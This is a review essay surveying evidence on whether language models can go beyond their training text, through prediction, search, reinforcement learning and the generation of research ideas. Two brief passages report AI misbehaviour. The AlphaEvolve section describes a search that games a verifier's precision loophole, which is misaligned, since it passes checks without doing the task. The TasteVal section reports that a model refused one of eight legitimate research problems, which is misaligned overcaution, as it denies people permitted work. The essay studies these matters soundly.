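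People who answer the question use the astronomy of their time, so a model that predicts their answers well will use it too, including its errors. People who complete the record write down what they saw, so to predict the record, the model should use any pattern it has found in earlier observations, even one that no astronomer knows. The same model would then give two different positions for Venus, and the one it gave when completing the record would be more accurate. If someone asked it whether the observations contain an undiscovered pattern, it would answer like a scientist of the time and say that none was known.

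An insight could be present in a model's predictions even if the model doesn't state it when asked. Cunningham suggests that researchers could find it by collecting many predicted observations and looking for the pattern in them, which leaves part of the discovery to people. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might also get the model to state the insight.

A model's output sometimes does reflect what it has inferred. After Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on distances to an unnamed city, labelled "City 50337", it could often identify the city. But no contributor had written a wrong answer about "City 50337", whereas a model trained on historical text would have many wrong answers about Venus in its training data. The gap between what a model infers and what it outputs should be widest where people already hold a mistaken theory, which is also where a new insight would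 be most valuable.

To test whether a model has learned something that people missed, researchers need outcomes, such as experimental results, that no one knew when the training text was written.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used a test that works like the unfinished record of Venus, because it asks the models no question. They took summaries of papers from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with the result changed but the text still coherent. For each version they computed the model's perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model:

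$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}$$

Here *L* is the model's total loss on the summary and *T* is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

The models chose the real result 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, chose it 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Among the fifth of experts who rated their own expertise highest on each item, accuracy was 66.2%. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, did better in this test than versions of the same models tuned for conversation.

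Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the papers, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in some form before training. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that contained the results, so they were also using the background and methods.

The test has a weakness, though, because scientists write a paper's summary after they know the result and choose the background to lead up to it. A model could therefore pick the real version partly because it fits the rest of the text better. The human experts saw the same text, but a model trained on millions of papers may be more sensitive to how summaries usually fit together. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well, and concludes that language models are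 general learners of patterns. That result makes it less likely that the models reason about an experiment as a neuroscientist would.

The study also did not compare the models with the best person on each question, which the super-strong standard requires. It does show that models and people find different items hard. The difficulty of items for a model correlated at only 0.15 with their difficulty for the experts, while the correlation between two models averaged 0.75. The models were probably right about a good number of results that most experts got wrong.

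Language models have also done well at predicting how people behave. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The simulated treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters.

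Economics allows a cleaner test because many economists publish a detailed plan before they run a study. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such plans to models without web access and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers, even though that method used results that had not yet come out when the studies began. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same effects, so the study shows that the models could make useful forecasts about new experiments, but not that their forecasts were better than economists' would have been.

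Experiments in the natural sciences have been harder to predict. For *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%, but the experts were much better at judging when they were right. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

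In the neuroscience test, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. This may be because Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the difference in perplexity, whereas Sehwag and colleagues used the models' stated confidence. The tests differ in many other ways, but we would expect this contrast if perplexity reflects a model's reliability better than its stated confidence does. The *SciPredict* results also come from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced.

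Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested more recent models as agents that could search the web, install software and run simulations for up to eight hours. The agents had to rank experiments by their outcome. In one task, they ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive by how much product each would yield. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, with safeguards against looking up the answers, average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478.

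Another 16 tasks used unpublished laboratory results, so no model could have trained on them. Twelve of the 13 agents did significantly better than random ranking on these tasks. This is good evidence that models can predict parts of the world that no one has written about. Scores on the public tasks were low partly because the researchers left out simple trends and chose most of the tasks in part for their difficulty.

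The agents' rankings correlated more with one another (0.52 on average) than with the experiments (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions that an outcome rises or falls steadily with some property. A vote among the agents would not remove such errors. More computation didn't help either. GPT-6 Astra did no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, though it typically took nearly five times as long.

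Together these studies suggest that models predict best where text is a rich source of evidence. People write constantly about how people behave, but much less about how one additive changes the yield of a reaction. Text may also be a rich source of evidence about world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading models had likely matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound because the comparison does not show how well superforecasters would do today.

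A model that predicts results can also help to choose between new ideas. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve them and half to make them worse. Five models then predicted the effect of each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the outcomes. At its lowest reasoning setting, they accounted for 35% of the variance, so written reasoning seems to have helped here, as Christiano expected.

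Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved a program by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But a forecaster with partial knowledge should make cautious predictions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who accounted for 49% of the variance would have predicted only about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too bold. Even a well-calibrated predictor will therefore, on average, underrate the new ideas that turn out best.

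Opus 5.5 can still pick out promising ideas. Under a simple statistical model, its top-ranked idea improves on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea on the list does. But finding the best idea requires running the experiments.

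## The view that new ideas need search and feedback

Some researchers think discoveries come mainly from trying ideas out, rather than from predicting which ones will work. They think human text gives a model a starting point, and the model goes further by making attempts and learning from the results.

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people have written. They say that finding these requires experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting and observing the consequences. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent standard.

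One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more, about a thousand for each human proof, by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. If human raters score an output before anyone acts on it, a model can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. They suggest that an agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits. Like Gopnik, they think that getting past such ideas takes contact with the world. Without it, they write, a system would become "an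 echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The argument is strongest when the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. Reading can't establish how patients will respond to a drug that nobody has tried. The argument is weaker when the evidence exists but nobody has put it together. Swanson, for example, got the idea of treating Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil from published papers alone.

Imitation and reward also work well together. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner with no reward cannot improve on a flawed expert. (ChessFormer, which avoided its teachers' random mistakes when sampled at a low temperature, is a partial exception.) Their program watches an expert and collects rewards, and it imitates the expert only while that seems worthwhile. It earned up to 130% more reward than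 a standard program that learned without an expert.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The best-known evidence for learning from experience comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions. The network then played against versions of itself and received a reward for winning. During matches, AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations before choosing each move.

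In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professionals watching. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, so a program that only predicted human moves would almost never have played it. AlphaGo played it because its search and its experience of playing itself indicated that the move was good.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used no human games. It was given the rules and began by playing at random. In each position, a network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search looked further ahead along the promising lines. Training then adjusted the network towards the moves that the search selected and towards the actual result of the game. The network was still learning to predict moves, but they were those of a stronger player, the network combined with search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won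 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Search mattered during play as well as in training. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 with search and about 3,055 without it.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can apply the rules to determine the winner quickly and without error, and a player has at most 361 points to choose from. A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step, which allows 10<sup>500</sup> different texts of only 100 tokens. A model that began by writing at random would almost never earn a reward.

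Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that reinforcement learning on a language model has to start from a base model that already writes sensibly. They add that training may then keep the model close to the base model, because text unlike anything the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

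### How search reaches a rare idea

If a model produces a certain idea with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that the idea appears at least once in *k* independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an idea on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000. A human player's chance of choosing move 37 was similarly 1 in 10,000. A low temperature makes such a search less effective because it makes rare ideas even less likely.

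A search that produces a new idea also produces thousands of other outputs, so it needs a very reliable verifier to pick out the right one. Suppose one output in 10,000 is right, and the verifier always accepts right outputs but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. After 10,000 attempts, it will have accepted, on average, one right output and about 100 wrong ones. For at least half of the accepted outputs to be right, the verifier can accept no more than about 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. In general, the share of wrong outputs it accepts must be about as low as the share of outputs that are right. A proof checker easily meets this condition, but a human reader or another language model may not.

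Search is much faster if the verifier scores partial progress. If an idea needs four separate improvements, each with a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of making all four in a single attempt is 1 in 10,000. But if the verifier gives a higher score after each improvement, and the model builds on its best attempt so far, the search takes about 40 attempts on average.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses partial credit of this kind. A person supplies a starting program and a verifier that runs and scores each program. Language models then propose changes to the program. AlphaEvolve stores the programs that do well and puts some of them in the prompt for the next round, so the models can improve on them.

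One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11. A program can output a list of positions for the spheres, and a verifier can check that none of them overlap and count them. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

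In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported how AlphaEvolve had done on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and found a better one on several. No contributor had these better answers, so they meet the super-strong standard on single questions. But this does not show that prediction alone could have found them. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did markedly worse without its evolutionary search, and also when it used only a small language model, so both the search and the model contributed. People also contributed by choosing the problems, writing the verifiers and sometimes giving hints.

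The verifiers were also a weak point. Tao describes a geometry problem in which certain distances between points had to be equal. The verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many points almost on top of one another, so the verifier could not distinguish the distances. A long search tends to find such loopholes because a loophole scores as well as a discovery and is often easier to reach.

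### Daydreaming without a cheap verifier

Most fields have nothing like a proof checker. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes a search that could run in any field. People often have ideas while their minds wander, but a language model normally runs only when someone gives it a task. Gwern suggests a loop that runs in the background:

1. Draw two concepts at random from a large store.
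2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model, the critic, rate the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, where they can combine with other concepts.

The proposal assumes that judging an idea is easier than having it, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. Gwern also argues that the loop would not soon run out of pairs of concepts to try, because each concept added to a store of a million creates a million new pairs. But nearly all pairs are useless, and Gwern guesses that the loop might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use of the model.

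The critic is probably a greater obstacle than the cost. If one pair in a million leads to something valuable, a critic that wrongly accepts 1% of the rest will approve about 10,000 bad ideas for every good one. A critic trained on the same text as the generator may also score the same wrong ideas highly. Gwern recognizes this danger and asks whether an outside judge should check results before the loop stores them. The loop seems better suited to shortlisting ideas than to making discoveries by itself. Cutting the number of candidates by 99% would still help a laboratory that can test only a few.

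The blogger Sean Goedecke tried to build the loop and found the first step surprisingly hard, because the model kept returning the same few facts when asked repeatedly for a concrete one. Goedecke instead asked Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline after another and combined the lists. The prototype produced a few promising ideas that were new to Goedecke, who then stopped working on it. Since nobody checked whether other people had already had those ideas, they are at most psychologically creative in Boden's sense.

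### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Unlike AlphaEvolve's search, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Researchers disagree about whether this change adds abilities or only brings out ones the base model already had.

They mostly use a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, researchers usually collect a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and compute

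$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. If 2 of 128 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is 75%.

A high pass@1 shows that a model is reliable, while pass@k at a large *k* shows how many problems it can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After tuning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

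Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with tuned versions on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images. The tuned models did better when *k* was small, but the untuned ones caught up and then overtook them as *k* grew. One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, through reinforcement learning on competition mathematics:

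| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. A tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the tuned model's solutions. They tested only two problems, but on those, the solutions looked like ones the base model would readily write.

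Yue and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which uses next-token prediction to train a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model did better than its base model at every *k*, so in this comparison models gained abilities from imitation but not from reinforcement learning.

### Lucky guesses

Success at a large *k* can be misleading, because wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right number. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. That many random guesses would include the right answer at least once 64% of the time.

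To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes get right without any reasoning. Of the hard problems they could judge, the base model had a sound solution to five of six, and the tuned model to four of six. The results followed the same pattern in programming, which gives better evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

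So luck doesn't explain the whole result, but it probably makes the base models look somewhat better at large *k* than they are. Memorized solutions may have the same effect, since the 2024 contest took place months before Qwen2.5 came out and its solutions could have been in the training text. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that examined the reasoning as well as the answer and reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

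If Yue and colleagues are right, their result is discouraging about reinforcement learning, but it also implies that a base model, trained only to predict text, can already produce correct solutions to hard problems. The difficulty lies in finding them among the wrong ones. However, the problems all had known solutions, and the training text probably contained many similar ones, so the result does not show that a base model's rare outputs include ideas that are new to people.

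### Why failure teaches so little

Cai and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning might not get past the base model. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

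Here *r̄* is the group's average reward, *σ<sub>r</sub>* is the standard deviation of its rewards, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the problem from the reward. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any attempt would appear in only about one of every 1,250 groups of eight, so the model seldom gets any reward to learn from on the problems that most need a new idea.

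Their remedy is to give the model a little help from a stronger one. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. On average across five models and three sets of problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while the version with help raised it by 9.8 points. This shows that the limit can move, but the help came from a model that could already solve the problems, and no such model exists for an idea that nobody has had.

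Longer training may raise this limit without a teacher model. The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its outputs varied. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

### Choosing a method or inventing one

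In experiments with commercial or open models, it is unclear what the base model had already learned. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by using an invented form of arithmetic in which the numbers 0 to 10 have scrambled names. In some problems the model was given a starting number and had to carry out a list of operations on it, and in others it was given the final result and had to find the starting number. A solver can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

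The researchers showed a model with 1.5 billion parameters examples of one method or both, then trained it with reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that had seen only the forward method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only the backward method at about 50%. Models that had seen both got at least 95% right, mainly because they learned which method to use for which problem. They also got better at carrying out the methods, but the researchers saw no new method emerge. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model's choice of method without producing a new one, but weaker evidence that it never produces one, because the model was small and had at most 1,000 steps of training.

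Contact with an environment might change this, as Silver and Sutton would expect. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as one for a film's director and then one for the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77. The tuned model solved all but one of those and five others, for a total of 81. It did slightly worse than the base model on a single attempt, so its advantage appeared only with more attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

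The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' claim that this is a real expansion of what the model can do. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 training problems, solved only 73 questions. The model trained with rewards solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and missed one that the imitator solved. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis suggests that reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability among strategies that the base model already had.

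### Building new skills from old ones

A model might also gain a new ability by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. After a model had learned the separate functions, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the result of another. It could then chain more functions than it had practised chaining. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and wrote expressions with structures they had not practised.

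The same thing happens with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. After this training, a model with four billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%.

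Training only on the separate skills is less reliable. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but still failed problems that required both. Problems that required a new kind of strategy come closest to Boden's transformational creativity, and accuracy on them stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills often fails to improve performance on combined tasks. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model needs to learn the separate skills from examples before rewards for combined tasks can help it generalize.

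Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, including one based on a Rubik's cube, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the tuned model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. The result probably differs because a longer problem in these systems only repeats the same kind of step, so these models, unlike those in *OMEGA* and unlike Swanson with fish oil, did not have to work out which skills to use.

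Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by multiplication. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, it gets five steps right with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, the probability that it completes all five steps becomes 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. They count this as a new ability because the model could not do the whole task before. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. With more attempts, a base model might therefore have solved some of the problems that it never solved in 128.

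Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model could produce anything, including a proof that nobody has thought of. Yue and colleagues note that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce such a proof. It is more useful to ask how many attempts a model would need, and small improvements can greatly reduce that number. Raising the accuracy per step from 95% to 99.9% raises the success rate of the 200-step calculation from about one in 28,000 to 82%.

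## Whether model output is original and varied

The views described so far imply different output when a request has many good answers. If models can only average, their stories and research proposals should be familiar and much alike. If they can combine what different contributors knew, some of their output should be new, and some of that should hold up when people test it.

Originality and variety are separate qualities. On a subject that people have covered thoroughly, a model that predicted human text perfectly and was sampled at a temperature of 1 would write nothing new, but its answers would vary as much as people's do. Another model might produce one new idea and repeat it every time. Researchers therefore have to measure originality by comparing each output with the training text, and variety by comparing it with the model's other outputs.

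### Creativity on a small scale

Both comparisons are exact in the artificial tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues designed. Their sibling task has five parents with 500 children each. Every training example names two children and then the parent they share, and the model has to write new examples from memory. The pun about spies and sneakers has the same structure. In the triangle task, the model learns which pairs of 999 points are linked and has to name three points that are all linked to one another. In two other tasks, which require no stored facts, the model writes a scrambled list of links that would form a circle or a line.

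The score is a fraction, in which "new" means absent from the training data:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of distinct outputs that are coherent and new}}{\text{number of all outputs}}$$

Suppose a model writes eight sibling examples. If three are incoherent, two copy the training data and one repeats an earlier output, only two count and the score is 25%. Ignoring the order of the two children, there are 623,750 correct examples, and the training data contained at most 50,000 of them. A model that had learned the whole family tree and chose evenly among the correct examples would therefore score above 90%.

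Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, in two ways. One version learned only by next-token prediction. The other also learned to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the earlier ones. On the sibling and triangle tasks, the second version scored nearly five times as high as the first. Small diffusion models, which start with a blank sequence and fill it in over many steps, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. In almost every setting, the main cause of low scores was copying from the training data, not nonsense or repetition.

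Nagarajan and colleagues think that next-token training misses patterns that a writer has to plan in advance. Each example gives two children and then their parent, so when the model predicts the parent, it only has to name the one that the preceding children share. The simplest way to plan an example is to choose the parent first, but nothing in the training pushes the model to do that. Instead, it has to learn which child can follow which. There are only 2,500 links between parents and children but more than 600,000 pairs of siblings, so this takes far more data. The researchers therefore call next-token training inefficient at these tasks rather than incapable of them, and they expect its disadvantage to shrink as the training data grow.

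Token order probably explains only part of the problem. Putting the parent first helped the next-token model, but it still scored far below a multi-token model trained on the original order.

The way the researchers elicited output also made a large difference. With ordinary temperature sampling, Gemma scored close to zero because it kept returning to the same output. The researchers then put ten random letters in front of each training example and gave the model new random letters during the test. The letters carried no information, yet the model wrote varied examples even at a temperature of 0. Nagarajan and colleagues don't fully understand why. They suggest that a random start lets the model settle on one plan at the outset instead of tracking many possible plans at every token. The method made no difference on news summaries, which leave less room for variety. *Multiple Token Divergence*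 (2025) reports that a change to how software picks tokens also raised scores on the same four tasks, beyond what adjusting the temperature could achieve.

These tasks test only very simple forms of Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity, since every new example follows the same pattern as the old ones. But the next-token models wrote some correct examples that were not in their training text, which a system that only repeated its contributors could not do.

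### Surprising chess puzzles

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained models on 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess. They counted a puzzle as counter-intuitive if a chess engine rated its solution poorly at first and highly only after a deep search. About 2.1% of the training puzzles met this standard, so a model that matched the training data perfectly would produce such puzzles 2.1% of the time. A model trained by next-token prediction produced them only 0.22% of the time, about a tenth of that rate.

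The best of several designs, which included diffusion models, reached 0.4%, so the loss is not limited to next-token prediction. It probably occurs because a surprising solution usually depends on the exact place of every piece, so one misplaced pawn can ruin it. The same mistake often doesn't ruin an ordinary position.

Reinforcement learning, with chess engines checking the puzzles, raised the share to 2.5%. When the reward depended only on quality, the model soon began repeating a single high-scoring puzzle, so Feng and colleagues withheld the reward from any puzzle too similar to earlier ones. Human experts rated a selection of the results as more creative than puzzles from chess books. The final share is only slightly higher than in the training data, but it shows that rewarding difference can restore something lost through imitation.

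### Research ideas before and after testing

Most studies of research proposals rely on experts, because no engine can score a proposal. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one idea each on topics such as factual accuracy and bias. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas scored 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

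Claude and the researchers did not work under the same conditions. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the model sampled extensively while each person contributed one idea. Claude wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and a ranking program chose among them. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, near the middle. But the ranking may have helped Claude less than these numbers suggest. On the study's own ideas, Claude's rankings agreed with the reviewers' only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

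Agreement among the reviewers was also low (56%). The study shows that experts found the model's ideas fresh on a first reading. It can't show that the ideas were new, because a reviewer who doesn't know the source of a copied idea may think it is original.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how the ideas fared in practice in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out an idea. Nineteen worked on a human idea and 24 on one of Claude's. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects blind.

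| Average score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Claude's ideas, on paper | Claude's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for Claude's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The researchers received their ideas at random, so the drop is not just the result of picking the highest-rated ideas and rating them again. After the work was done, the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance, and the novelty scores were almost equal. The follow-up therefore removes the evidence that Claude was more original than the experts, but it doesn't show that Claude was less original.

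### Copying and recombining

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that a proposal was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents written by language models, most of them by a cheaper version of the 2024 system. They gave 36% of the documents one of the two highest scores for similarity to existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the suspected sources, who confirmed the resemblance for 24% of the documents. The system's own check for copying had missed these proposals. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published.

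The confirmed cases are real, and readers can inspect them. But the experts examined no human proposals, so nobody knows how many would have failed the same search. Researchers who wrote a source also have some reason to see their own work in someone else's.

The two highest scores also mean different things. A score of 5 meant that the proposed method matched an existing one step for step, and the source authors confirmed this score for 14% of the documents. A score of 4, confirmed for another 10%, meant that much of the method mixed parts of two or three earlier papers without credit. Leaving out the credit is a serious fault in a scientist, but mixing known parts is also how combinational creativity works. The experts judged 4% of the documents completely original and another 28% mostly new.

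### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and the strongest recent evidence comes from ideas that researchers tested automatically. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and a hidden test set determined the score. Twenty-four experts worked on the problems with the same coding agent and limits on computing time. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though it refused one of the eight problems.

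Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model with web access search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned submissions followed an existing recipe.
- Composed submissions joined existing parts in a combination that the literature did not contain.
- Modified submissions changed the structure of at least one existing part.
- Invented submissions contained at least one part that did not exist in the literature.

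None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions in the models' more successful runs were composed. The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none of those was invented either.

This is good evidence for recombination. Models now combine known parts in ways that the literature does not contain, and the results hold up on data the models have not seen. The absence of inventions doesn't show that models lack an ability that people have, because the experts invented nothing either. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one graphics processor, and a clear score rewarded steady improvement, so the experts had little reason to invent anything.

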